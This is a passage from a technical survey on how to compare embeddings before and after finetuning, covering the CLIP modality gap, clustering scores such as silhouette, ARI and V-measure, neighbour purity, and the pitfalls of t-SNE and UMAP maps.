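### Gap changes in finetuned models

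Mager and colleagues also finetuned CLIP on the same photographs with other losses. Across all their models, including the low- and high-temperature ones, the gap was only loosely related to performance. One of the other losses, xNCE, replaces some of the non-matching image-text pairs in the contrastive loss with pairs of two images or two texts, so moving the images as a group away from the texts no longer lowers the loss.

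| Loss in Mager and colleagues' runs | Distance between centroids | Mean distance of matching pairs | Right caption first | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, low temperature | 0.88 | 1.38 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard, high temperature | 0.02 | 0.16 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Standard with added alignment terms | 0.12 | 0.70 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% mixing | 0.12 | 0.83 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
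| xNCE, 50% mixing | 0.05 | 0.48 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

The high-temperature model had the closest matching pairs but was the worst at matching. The size of the gap alone was not enough to tell which model was best. Two models with the same centroid distance, 0.12, differed by about ten points on ImageNet, and the distance ranged from 0.05 to 0.88 among the four models that matched captions about equally well.

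In other cases the gap shrinks and performance improves. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues, 2025) replaced each image with a detailed description written by a vision-language model, and used one text encoder for both the descriptions and the search queries. It reports that the centroid distance between long descriptions and short captions fell from 0.476 before finetuning to 0.260 after. It also reports a distance of 1.008, but that is for SigLIP, a different model that embeds the images themselves, so it isn't part of the before-and-after comparison.

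Finetuning that encoder on 1.5 million descriptions also raised recall at 1 when searching for images with captions, from 69.5% to 79.2% on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. Unrelated descriptions became less similar to each other, and so did unrelated captions. The better results could come from this wider spread rather than the smaller gap. Ntinou and colleagues show the distances on two-dimensional projections. Such a projection can only shorten distances, so if they measured the gap on the projections, the distances in the full embedding space may be larger.

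Peng and colleagues finetuned CLIP on 11 classification datasets, one after another, and measured the gap on each one throughout. The gap on a dataset changed abruptly when the model trained on it, which they regard as a normal sign of learning. They were more concerned about changes on the other datasets. Methods with large changes there also tended to lose accuracy, as well as recall on Flickr30k, which was not used in training. They conclude that drift in the gap is a "reliable proxy for embedding-space collapse".

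That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Their measure of the gap uses only matching pairs. On the circle, it falls from 0.66 to 0.07 in Finetune 2, although no ranking changed and nothing collapsed. The association also comes from comparing a handful of training methods. The most stable one, their own, includes a term that keeps the model's image-text similarities close to those of the original CLIP on a set of reference images. Such a term could preserve both the gap and the accuracy without either causing the other. Their practical advice is still sound when applied to control sets. If the gap on everyday photographs changes unexpectedly after finetuning on pathology slides, that is a good reason to test whether the model can still match everyday photographs with their captions.

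### What happens when researchers close the gap

Peng and colleagues' reading concerns unplanned changes. Several studies from 2026 close the gap deliberately and test whether the model gets better. Sato and colleagues did this by shifting images and texts towards each other along the gap vector g, the difference between the image centroid and the text centroid:

$$x'=x-\alpha g\qquad t'_c=t_c+\alpha g$$

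Here $t_c$ is the text vector for class c. At α = 0.5 the centroids coincide, before the vectors are rescaled to length 1. The new inner product $x'\cdot t'_c$ equals the old score plus some terms that are the same for every class and one that differs between classes, $-\alpha\, g\cdot t_c$. This last term raises or lowers each class's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the image. If an image is 0.02 more similar to the right class than to a wrong one, but $-g\cdot t_c$ is 0.05 higher for the wrong class, then at α = 0.5 the wrong class gains 0.025 relative to the right one and scores higher.

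They tested this on ten image classification datasets. Small shifts often helped, but larger ones reduced accuracy and crowded the predictions into a few classes. At the shift with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong and only 5,238 wrong ones became correct. On average, 67% of the new errors in each dataset were images wrongly assigned to just five classes. The classes with the largest bonuses tended to receive too many images. Subtracting the bonuses reduced the crowding on every dataset and partly restored accuracy on most of them.

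The evidence for a causal link is good for this simple shift but weaker for methods that close the gap by further training. With one such method, CLIPRefine, the gap shrank while accuracy held steady or improved, and predictions were much less crowded than under the strong shift. Within most datasets, more crowding still went with lower accuracy, but this is only a correlation.

Counting how many images each model assigns to each class is an easy check for any before-and-after comparison. The counts need to be compared with the true labels, because an accurate classifier should give uneven counts on an uneven dataset. On Caltech101, the most uneven of the ten datasets, CLIPRefine raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.1% while the model's predictions became slightly more concentrated.

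The effect of closing the gap also depends on the task and the method. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) studied CLIP and SigLIP models without finetuning them. In 23 combinations of model and dataset, a single direction accounted for at least 94% of the squared distance between the centroids. They modified the vectors in four ways and tested them on three tasks: zero-shot classification, ordinary retrieval between images and texts, and mixed retrieval, which ranks images and texts in the same list of results.

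| Change to the vectors in Sharma and Saxena's tests | Classification accuracy | Ordinary retrieval, mean recall | Mixed retrieval, ranking score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average offset along the main gap direction | −2.1 points | −6.9 points | +0.132 |
| Delete the gap direction from each vector | −2.1 points | −7.1 points | +0.135 |
| Delete the gap direction and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 points | −14.3 points | +0.122 |
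| Subtract the full image and text centroids and rescale | +2.5 points | −1.4 points | +0.169 |

In mixed retrieval, the original models fail almost completely because they rank other images above the query image's own caption. Removing the gap helps here, whichever method one uses. In classification, subtracting the offset gives each class a fixed bonus or penalty, much as in Sato and colleagues' analysis. Deleting the direction and rescaling does more harm because the shortened vectors have different lengths, so rescaling multiplies each candidate's score by a different factor.

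Two models with similar accuracy may still give different answers for many individual images. Subtracting the offset changed 27% of the classifications, although accuracy fell by only two points. About 7.8% of images went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, while the rest of the changes replaced one wrong class with another.

Chowers and colleagues narrowed the gap without losing accuracy. They removed from the gap vector every direction along which the texts differ from one another, then used the result to shift the texts. This shift changes the squared distance from an image to each text by the same amount, so the nearest text stays the same. This is compatible with Sato and colleagues' experiment, where some classes gained on others because the gap vector was not perpendicular to the differences between the class texts.

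The shift narrowed the gap, and random noise in the text vectors then changed the nearest text less often. Accuracy on reworded answers to visual questions also improved. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure these benefits. A finetuned model with a smaller gap might therefore be more robust even if its recall is unchanged, which can be tested with reworded captions.

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions responsible for the gap. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Some directions were active for both images and texts, and others for only one. Deleting the second kind merged the two sets of embeddings almost completely, whereas moving the centroids together left them clearly separated. Sharma and Saxena found that some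 separation remained in 21 of 23 cases after they subtracted the centroids.

Deleting these directions hardly affected retrieval in five of the six models that Dhimoïla and colleagues tested. The exception was the smallest CLIP model, which scored 0.125 on their measure of lost recall, compared with 0.021 or less for the others. They measured this on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which missed between 12% and 26% of the variation in the original vectors, so the result may not fully apply to the models themselves.

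These studies suggest an extra baseline that takes little compute and is worth running before crediting finetuning with better recall. It involves subtracting the image centroid from the images and the text centroid from the texts in the base model, rescaling, and measuring recall again. On the circle, this alone puts all four images nearest to the right text. The base model had already placed the A images and the B images on different parts of the circle, but recall didn't reflect this because of where the texts were. If a finetuned model does no better than the centred base model, the training may have done little more than correct an offset. The centroids depend on the mix of classes, so it is safer to compute them on a separate sample with the same mix, as Sharma and Saxena did.

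### Whether image-to-image similarity is trustworthy

The contrastive loss in CLIP compares images with texts but never with other images. Some researchers conclude from this that distances between images are unreliable, an idea called the intra-modal misalignment hypothesis. If they are right, it would be risky to compare an image's nearest neighbours before and after finetuning, or to use combined scores such as the Inter-Intra Modal Measure, which use both image-to-image and image-to-text similarity.

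The usual argument is that the loss doesn't seem to constrain the distance between two photographs, because they can be equally similar to the text "cat" whether they are close together or far apart. Mistretta and colleagues supported this hypothesis in 2025 with a simple set of cat and dog photographs, on which CLIP was much worse at finding images of the same animal when the query was an image than when it was text. They also improved image search by converting the query image into an artificial word and embedding it with the text encoder.

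Herzog and Wang, in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, dispute both the argument and the evidence. They reply that an image's similarities to many texts can determine its position, even though its similarity to a single text cannot. If the embeddings have d dimensions, the similarities of an image to d suitable texts form d linear equations in its d coordinates. Solving them gives the image's exact position and therefore its similarity to every other image.

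The algebra is correct if none of the texts is a combination of the others. But it shows only that exact image-text similarities determine the image-image ones, and a trained model's similarities are not exact. If the texts hardly vary along some direction, a small error in the image-text similarities can cause a large error in the image's position. Herzog and Wang note that real training has no fixed texts as anchors, and they offer a second derivation that doesn't need them.

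Their experiments are more persuasive. On the cat and dog photographs, CLIP scored 87.1 when searching with an image and 99.3 when searching with text. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images alone, scored only 81.8 and 84.3 when searching with an image. So the lack of image-to-image comparison in CLIP's training can't be the main reason for its lower score with images. Two photographs of different animals may share a sofa, a pose or a style, and an image query doesn't specify which feature to match.

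Two other comparisons suggest the same conclusion, but neither isolates the effect of the loss because the models learned from different data. SigLIP 2 adds an image-only objective to SigLIP's training, yet the distributions of similarity between images are nearly identical in the two models. In a classification test with 16 example images per class and no texts, SigLIP reached 82.5% and DINOv2 78.2%, but CLIP reached only 73.5%.

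Herzog and Wang suggest another possible reason the artificial words work, that squeezing an image into one word removes everything except its main subject. To test this, they kept only the directions along which the texts for ImageNet's categories vary most. For the smaller CLIP model, this raised the average image-search score over 13 datasets from 41.6 to 49.0, compared with 42.9 for the artificial words. The gain was about as large for SigLIP 2 as for SigLIP, so it doesn't seem to come from repairing a fault of text-only supervision. The same step lowered scores by 2.3 points for finding driving scenes with the same weather and by 1.0 point for finding those with the same time of day.

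These experiments do not strictly disprove the hypothesis, but the evidence favours using image-to-image similarity, as long as one remembers that it mixes the main subject with background, style and other features. For pathology slides, one could measure it both with the full vectors and with only the directions along which the diagnosis texts vary. If finetuning hasn't rotated the space, those directions should come from the base model and stay the same before and after finetuning. Otherwise, each model needs its own directions from the same list of diagnoses.

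## Comparing clusters, neighbours and two-dimensional maps

If image-to-image similarity is reasonably trustworthy, it is worth comparing which inputs each model groups together. A finetuned pathology model might separate two diagnoses that the base model had mixed. Researchers usually cluster each model's embeddings of the comparison set, score the clusters against the domain's labels, and inspect the inputs that changed cluster or neighbours. Many also plot the embeddings on a two-dimensional map.

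### Clustering each space

The most common method, k-means, divides the inputs into k clusters. It picks k starting centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This lowers the sum

$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in c}\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2$$

where $\mu_c$ is the centre of cluster c. The result depends on the starting centres, so it is normal to run k-means with ten or more random seeds and keep the run with the lowest sum.

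k-means puts every input into some cluster, even if it doesn't belong anywhere. A density-based method such as HDBSCAN looks for regions where the points lie closer together than in their surroundings, and labels the rest as noise. It needs a minimum cluster size instead of k. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tried both methods on 25,000 sentences from the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a text-only language model. HDBSCAN found better-separated clusters but labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise, so the researchers used k-means for their main analysis. In a before-and-after comparison, the share of noise is worth reporting for both models. If it differs, scores computed only on the clustered inputs describe different inputs in each model.

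One can set k to the number of domain labels or choose it from the data, usually with the silhouette score. For input i, let $a_i$ be the mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b_i$ the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

and the silhouette score is the average of $s_i$ over all inputs. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025), for example, tries six values of k between 3 and 100 and keeps the one with the highest silhouette.

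The chosen k can depend on the range searched. Hamara and Rivas (2024), in *From Latent to Engine Manifolds*, clustered 50,000 online listings for car parts using ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text, audio and other inputs in one space. They searched from 2 to 20 clusters, with ten seeds for each k, and 20 was best. A best value at the edge of the range usually means the range is too narrow, and when they extended it to 250, the best value was 37. The silhouette also tends to be higher for a few large clusters when the groups are poorly separated, according to *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025), a study of clustering in networks.

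For these reasons it is safer to use the same number of clusters, k, for both models and repeat the comparison over a range of values. *Claim2Vec* (2026), which finetunes a text model to group similar fact-checking claims, scores its clusters at every k within 10% of the true number of clusters. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) clustered base and finetuned text models separately with 600 clusters per layer and found the same patterns with other values of k. If the finetuned model beats the base model at k = 12 but not at 10 or 14, the improvement is probably due to chance.

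The random seed needs a similar check. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) varied k from 2 to 35 and measured how well the clusterings from different seeds agreed. If two runs with different seeds on the same base model assign a third of the inputs to different clusters, a similar difference between the base and finetuned models is not evidence that finetuning changed the embedding space.

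### Scoring the clusters against domain labels

The silhouette can use domain labels in place of clusters, with $a_i$ as the mean distance to inputs that share the label. It then measures how compact and well separated the diagnoses are. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) instead compares a clustering with the labels and doesn't use distances at all. Of all M pairs of inputs, suppose that R have the same label, S are in the same cluster, and T are both. Then

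$$\text{ARI}=\frac{T-RS/M}{\tfrac12(R+S)-RS/M}$$

RS/M is the number of shared pairs expected by chance. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares language models' clusters with human categories, uses the standard interpretation of the score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The V-measure combines two questions: whether each cluster contains only one label (homogeneity, h) and whether each label falls in only one cluster (completeness, c):

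$$h=1-\frac{H(L|K)}{H(L)}\qquad c=1-\frac{H(K|L)}{H(K)}\qquad V=\frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

H(L) is the uncertainty (entropy) about an input's label, and H(L|K) is the uncertainty that remains when its cluster is known. Unlike ARI, the V-measure is not corrected for chance. It tends to rise with the number of clusters, which is another reason to keep k the same.

In the circle example, the base model has A images at 0° and 10° and B images at 20° and 30°. With angles as distances, the image at 0° has a = 10° and b = 25°, which gives a silhouette of 0.60. The image at 10° has a = 10° and b = 15°, which gives 0.33. The B images have the same two scores, so the average silhouette is 0.47.

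| | Base model | Finetune 1 | Finetune 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette of the images by class | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| ARI, two clusters, images only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ARI, two clusters, images and texts together | −0.22 | 1 | 0.32 |

Finetune 1 moved the B images away from the A images, so the silhouette rose. ARI for the images stayed at 1 because k-means already separated the classes in the base model. Finetune 2 moved only the texts, so neither image score changed.

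The silhouette also depends on the choice of distance. With 1 − cosine in place of the angle, the base model's silhouette is 0.72 and Finetune 1's is 0.97, even though each model's embeddings are unchanged. Silhouettes from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same distance.

A low silhouette can still be well above chance. *FailureScope* (2026) clustered benchmark tasks, mainly by which language models failed on them, and got a silhouette of only 0.119. It then shuffled each model's results across tasks 1,000 times, keeping the original cluster labels, and the real score was well outside the range of the shuffled ones. However, the clustering algorithm had fitted those labels to the real data, so they were almost bound to fit shuffled data worse. Clustering each shuffled dataset afresh would be a stricter test. Diagnoses avoid this problem because they exist before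 the clustering, so one can shuffle them among the slides.

*Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2025) found that finetuning raised the silhouette in most cases for words such as "uh" and "yeah", and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the embeddings with replacement. Resampling with replacement raises the silhouette because it puts exact copies of a vector in the same cluster, at distance zero. Drawing 80% of the inputs without replacement avoids these copies.

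Poor clusters also don't prove that a model lacks the information, so *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* trained linear classifiers on the same vectors. A classifier can use a direction that accounts for very little of the distance between inputs, whereas k-means depends mostly on the directions with the most variation.

### Matching clusters and reading what changed

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 3 in the base model need not correspond to cluster 3 in the finetuned model. Given the number of inputs that each base cluster shares with each finetuned cluster, the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total. The Jaccard index measures the overlap of each matched pair as the number of inputs in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them.

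Suppose a base cluster holds 60 lung tumour slides and the finetuned model splits it into 35 adenocarcinomas and 25 squamous cell carcinomas. One-to-one matching pairs the old cluster with the group of 35, at a Jaccard index of 0.58, and the other 25 slides count as having moved elsewhere. Yet this split may be what the hospital wanted the model to learn. Listing which old clusters each new cluster's members came from shows such splits and mergers.

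The next step is to read the inputs in each cluster. Hamara and Rivas looked at the ten listings nearest to each cluster's centre. Nineteen of the 20 clusters corresponded to a kind of part or vehicle, such as trailer hitches or lights. The remaining cluster held more than 30% of the listings and consisted of posts by sellers breaking up whole cars, with long lists of parts and many photographs. Inputs near the centre are the most typical, so a random sample from each cluster shows better how mixed it is.

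Neighbour lists don't require a choice of clusters. For each input, one lists its k nearest other inputs in each model and counts how many share its label:

$$\text{purity}_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbf 1[y_j=y_i]$$

$N_k(i)$ is the neighbour list for input i, and $y_i$ is its label. On the circle, the A image at 10° is equally close to an A image at 0° and a B image at 20° in the base model. In Finetune 1, the A image at 0° is its only nearest neighbour. The clusters are the same in both models, so comparing them does not reveal this change.

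A pathologist can compare the old and new lists for a random sample of slides whose neighbours changed, without knowing which model produced which list. Including lists from a control model shows how often the pathologist prefers the new neighbours when the model had no chance to learn pathology. (The share of neighbours that stay the same can also serve as a score for the whole space.)

### Clusters that separate images from texts

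When images and texts are clustered together, the modality gap can determine the clusters. In the circle's base model, k-means puts all four images in one cluster and both texts in the other, so the joint ARI is below zero. In Finetune 2, the joint ARI rises to 0.32 because the texts moved next to the images, although the model still classifies only two of the four images correctly.

*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap matters little for retrieval but a lot for clustering. Retrieval depends only on which text is nearest, while k-means depends on the distances themselves. If the images of a class lie on one side of the gap and its texts on the other, both are far from the centre they should share.

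To test this, they trained models with three losses on four datasets. Two of the losses were versions of CLIP's contrastive loss, one with a trainable temperature and the other with a fixed one. The third added a term that pulls matching pairs together and another that spreads the midpoints of the pairs apart. The table gives the results for COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and MSR-VTT, a set of captioned videos with sound.

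| Dataset and loss | Distance between centroids | V-measure | Right match first |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, trainable temperature | 0.47 | 13.0% | 74.6% |
| COCO, fixed temperature | 0.12 | 13.0% | 73.2% |
| COCO, added terms | 0.03 | 23.6% | 70.3% |
| MSR-VTT, trainable temperature | 0.29 | 23.3% | 34.2% |
| MSR-VTT, fixed temperature | 0.19 | 31.3% | 34.8% |
| MSR-VTT, added terms | 0.07 | 32.1% | 32.8% |

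The added terms improved clustering on both datasets, but recall at 1 fell by 4.3 percentage points on COCO, which is more than the "marginal" effect on retrieval that the researchers describe. On CIFAR-10, where the only texts are ten class names, the centroid distance fell from 0.86 to 0.09 and the V-measure rose by less than a point.

The COCO results also give reason to doubt the explanation. Fixing the temperature removed about three quarters of the distance between the centroids but did not change the V-measure. In the model with a trainable temperature, matching pairs were 1.15 apart on average and the centroids were 0.47 apart, so the common offset accounted for about a sixth of the squared distance between an image and its caption. Most of the clustering gain on COCO probably came from bringing images closer to their captions and spreading the pairs out, rather than from removing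 the offset.

A separate test on MSR-VTT provides more direct evidence. Grassucci and colleagues shifted the embeddings of an already trained model until the gap closed, which raised the V-measure by 17.5 points and hardly changed retrieval. As with recall, a finetuned model could therefore score better on clustering merely because training corrected an offset.

Clustering the images alone avoids the problem. Hamara and Rivas instead averaged each image with its text, so that every listing became a single point, but the average hides whether finetuning moved the image, the text or both. If an application needs mixed clusters, they are worth scoring against the labels "image" and "text" as well as the diagnoses.

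### Clusters by scanner, source or style

Images can also cluster by where they came from. The simplest check is to compute the silhouette twice, once with the diagnosis as the label and once with the scanner. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) did something similar for text-only language models. The researchers wrote two sets of texts about emotions, one full of emotional keywords and one in clinical language without them, and scored the hidden states by emotion and by set.

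| Model in *Whether, Not Which* | Silhouette by emotion | Silhouette by set of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Llama-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.091 | 0.066 |

The base model grouped the texts mainly by style. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, texts about grief in the two styles lay closer to each other than to texts about rage. Four of the six models tested still grouped mainly by set. Comparing across a row slightly understates the grouping by emotion, because with more categories the nearest other category tends to be closer, which lowers the silhouette. Comparing down a column doesn't have this problem.

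Finetuning can also strengthen the wrong grouping. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), the late layers of finetuned models grouped multiple-choice questions by answer letter. When the models saw five worked examples in the prompt instead of being finetuned, their early layers grouped the questions more clearly by subject. Someone who looked only at how distinct the clusters were could mistake grouping by answer letter for knowledge of the subjects.

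Biologists face the same problem when they combine single-cell measurements from several laboratories. They want cells of the same type to lie together whichever laboratory measured them, and often use the silhouette to check. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals that used the silhouette to test whether laboratory effects had been removed, and they argue against this use.

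Their main objection applies directly to finetuned models. The silhouette was designed to choose the number of clusters within one embedding, using clusters found by an algorithm. Biologists instead use it to compare embeddings, with fixed labels as the clusters. A cell type may form a long or irregular shape, which lowers the silhouette even if the cells are sensibly placed. In bone marrow data from several sites, the silhouette by cell type was nearly the same for the uncorrected embedding and a poorly corrected one, whereas ARI and normalised mutual information, a score closely related to the V-measure, ranked the embeddings as expected.

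A second problem is that a low silhouette does not prove that scanners no longer matter. Suppose two scanners in one hospital produce thoroughly mixed embeddings, and so do two scanners in another, but the two hospitals' embeddings remain far apart. Each slide's nearest other cluster is then the one from the other scanner in the same hospital, so the silhouette by scanner is about zero despite the difference between hospitals. Rautenstrauch and Ohler avoid this by defining $b_i$ as the mean distance to the members of all other clusters. Scoring by hospital as well as by scanner would also reveal the difference in this example.

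### Tight clusters that the training loss guarantees

If finetuning uses class labels, tighter clusters may follow from the loss alone. Suppose training raises every slide's cosine with the text for its diagnosis to at least c. Each slide is then at most arccos c from the text, so two slides with the same diagnosis are at most 2 arccos c apart and their cosine is at least 2c² − 1. With c = 0.9, every pair of slides with the same label has a cosine of at least 0.62, whatever the slides show.

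The silhouette formula doesn't depend on what the labels mean. A large enough network could memorise a random assignment of the training slides to five groups and form five tight clusters. The silhouette on those slides might then be excellent, but it would be about zero on held-out slides with random labels, because random labels have no pattern that generalises.

Real labels do carry information, but the clusters can still improve far more than the model's abilities. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, counted how many clusters it took to cover the embeddings if each cluster could contain only one label and the regions spanned by the clusters could not overlap. They also trained a small neural network on the frozen vectors to predict the labels. These are the results for the smallest model they tested:

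| Task | Clusters, base | Clusters, finetuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3,936 | 20 | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 653 | 46 | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| Function of a preposition | 402 | 40 | 74.1% | 74.4% |
| Category of a sentence | 399 | 51 | 68.1% | 84.0% |

For parts of speech, the number of clusters fell by more than 99% while accuracy rose by less than a point. Finetuning made the labels much easier to separate, but the base model's vectors already contained most of the information. Only the last task had a large gain in accuracy along with simpler clusters.

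Zhou and Srikumar also compared the distances between label clusters in the training data with those in the test data. In a somewhat larger BERT, the correlation between these distances fell after finetuning on every task for which they report it. On the task of classifying prepositions by function, it fell from 0.82 to 0.44, and accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.1%. Accuracy fell only on this task, so the result doesn't establish a general rule. It is still a good reason not to judge clusters on training data.

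Sometimes a domain's groups already exist before finetuning. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) reports that text-only language models separated queries from different domains in their hidden states, and that finetuning left this separation largely unchanged. The effect of finetuning can also depend on the task. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) found that training a model to classify parts of a program's syntax made its clusters match syntactic categories better. Training it to detect compile errors made them match slightly worse, perhaps because the model had begun to group code in a different way.

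A stronger test scores the clusters against labels that the finetuning didn't use. If the hospital trained its model on diagnoses, held-out slides could be scored by tumour grade within each diagnosis. The loss doesn't directly force slides of the same grade together, so better grouping by grade would be more informative than better grouping by diagnosis. This test only works if the captions don't mention the grade, and it still requires checking whether scanner differences explain the grouping.

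### What two-dimensional maps preserve

An embedding may have 768 coordinates, and no map can keep all the distances between such points. Each method gives up something different.

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the vectors onto the directions in which they vary most. Projection never lengthens distances, so groups that are far apart on a PCA map are also far apart in the full space. Groups that overlap on the map may still be separated in a direction the map leaves out. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) describes PCA as less suitable than t-SNE or UMAP for finding clusters, but finds that researchers often use it for that.

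t-SNE tries to keep each input's neighbours nearby. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between inputs i and j in the full space, it first computes

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{m\neq i}e^{-d_{im}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

which one can read as the probability that i would pick j as a neighbour. It then averages the two directions to get $p_{ij}$, computes a similar quantity $q_{ij}$ from the positions on the map, and moves the points to reduce $\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

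The width $\sigma_i$ adapts to each point so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. Points in a dense cluster get a smaller width than points in a loose one, so the two clusters can take up similar areas on the map. For pairs of points in well-separated clusters, $p_{ij}$ is close to zero however far apart the clusters are, so the size of the gap between them on the map carries little information.

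*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows how badly this can mislead. Adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction above by the same factor. For example, if a dataset has two clusters, with inputs at distance 1 from members of their own cluster and 2 from members of the other, the silhouette is 0.5. Adding 99 to the squared distances changes the distances to 10 and about 10.15 and lowers the silhouette to 0.015, but the t-SNE map stays the same.

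For vectors of length 1, adding a constant to the squared distance between every pair of different inputs is the same as lowering all their cosines by the same amount. If finetuning spreads the images out evenly in this way, a t-SNE map won't show it.

Similar data can also produce very different t-SNE maps. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. The resulting maps varied widely depending on the changes, and some had clear clusters. In another test, adding one point at the mean of a dataset made the two clusters on its map disappear. Outliers are a further problem because t-SNE often places them inside a cluster.

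Still, earlier theoretical work found that t-SNE shows clusters when they are compact and well separated in the full space. Bergam and colleagues constructed many of their examples deliberately, so the examples show what can happen but not how often it does. But distances between points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and t-SNE is least stable on such data.

UMAP links each input to its nearest neighbours and places linked inputs close together on the map. It too preserves local neighbourhoods better than large distances. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the relative positions and sizes of clusters on t-SNE and UMAP maps may not match those in the original space. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that researchers often interpret the distances between clusters on such maps.

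Separately fitted maps of the base and finetuned models are also hard to compare by position. Rotating or reflecting a t-SNE map doesn't change its loss, and a new seed can arrange the clusters differently. A cluster of tumours that moves from the left of one map to the right of the other may not have moved in the embedding space.

Fitting one map to both sets of vectors gives them common axes, but if finetuning has rotated the whole space, the base and finetuned points can form separate groups even though the similarities within each model are unchanged. It is more useful to compare patterns, such as whether two diagnoses overlap. One can repeat each map with several seeds and perplexities, then check the pattern with neighbour purity in the full space. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) labels its t-SNE plots "illustrative only" and relies on ARI to compare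 clusters with task categories.

The largest source of variation can also dominate a map. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) mapped 757 finetuned text-only language models, placing each model as a point according to the probabilities it gave to texts. The layout followed the family of the base model rather than the finetuning data. Finetuning datasets are therefore easier to compare on a map of models that share a base model.

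### Reading domain gains off a t-SNE map

In *DocMMIR*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide a map that can be tested against retrieval results. They finetuned CLIP to find whole documents from a written query, using 450,000 Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and slide presentations. Each document's embedding was a weighted sum of its text vector and the average of its image vectors. They plotted the embeddings before and after finetuning with t-SNE, using one seed and a perplexity of 30, and drew arrows between the averages.

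Their retrieval score, MRR@10, is an average over all queries. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the right document, or zero if that document isn't in the top ten.

| Documents | Li and colleagues' reading of the map | MRR@10, base | MRR@10, finetuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Compact before, stable after | 0.325 | 0.773 | 0.448 |
| Scientific papers | Largest shift | 0.095 | 0.404 | 0.309 |
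| Slide presentations | Least improvement | 0.196 | 0.322 | 0.126 |

The map suggests the right answer for the slides, but Wikipedia had the largest absolute gain even though its points looked stable. The papers did gain most in relative terms, with a score about 4.2 times as high as before, but Wikipedia's score was still 2.4 times as high, which a reader would not expect from the map.

This is not surprising, because the model has to rank the right Wikipedia article above nearly 390,000 others. The result therefore depends on small differences within the Wikipedia group, which the ellipses and average arrows on the map don't show. Queries can move closer to the right articles while the group as a whole stays where it is.

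Li and colleagues attribute the weak result for slides to their sparse and fragmented text. The training mix is another possible cause, since 80% of its documents came from Wikipedia and only 6% were slide presentations. With text alone, a model trained only on slides scored 0.466 on slides, compared with 0.330 for a model trained on the full mix. The map doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out what changed, one could take each query's ten nearest documents from its own domain in both models and count how often the correct document moved ahead of nearby incorrect ones.

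## Measuring how far the whole space has changed

Clusters and neighbour lists show what happened to particular inputs. A single number for how much of the base model's arrangement survives in each finetuned model also helps when comparing several. Four common scores of this kind are RSA, CKA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap. None of them measures whether the change was an improvement.

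### Why coordinates are a poor guide

The most obvious score is the average cosine similarity between an input's old vector and its new one. But rotating the whole space, which changes none of the model's similarities, can bring this score down to 0. Turning every image and text on the circle by 90° would do so. In more dimensions, multiplying all the vectors by any orthogonal matrix Q, which is a rotation or a reflection, also keeps the similarities the same:

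$$(Qu)\cdot(Qv)=u\cdot v$$

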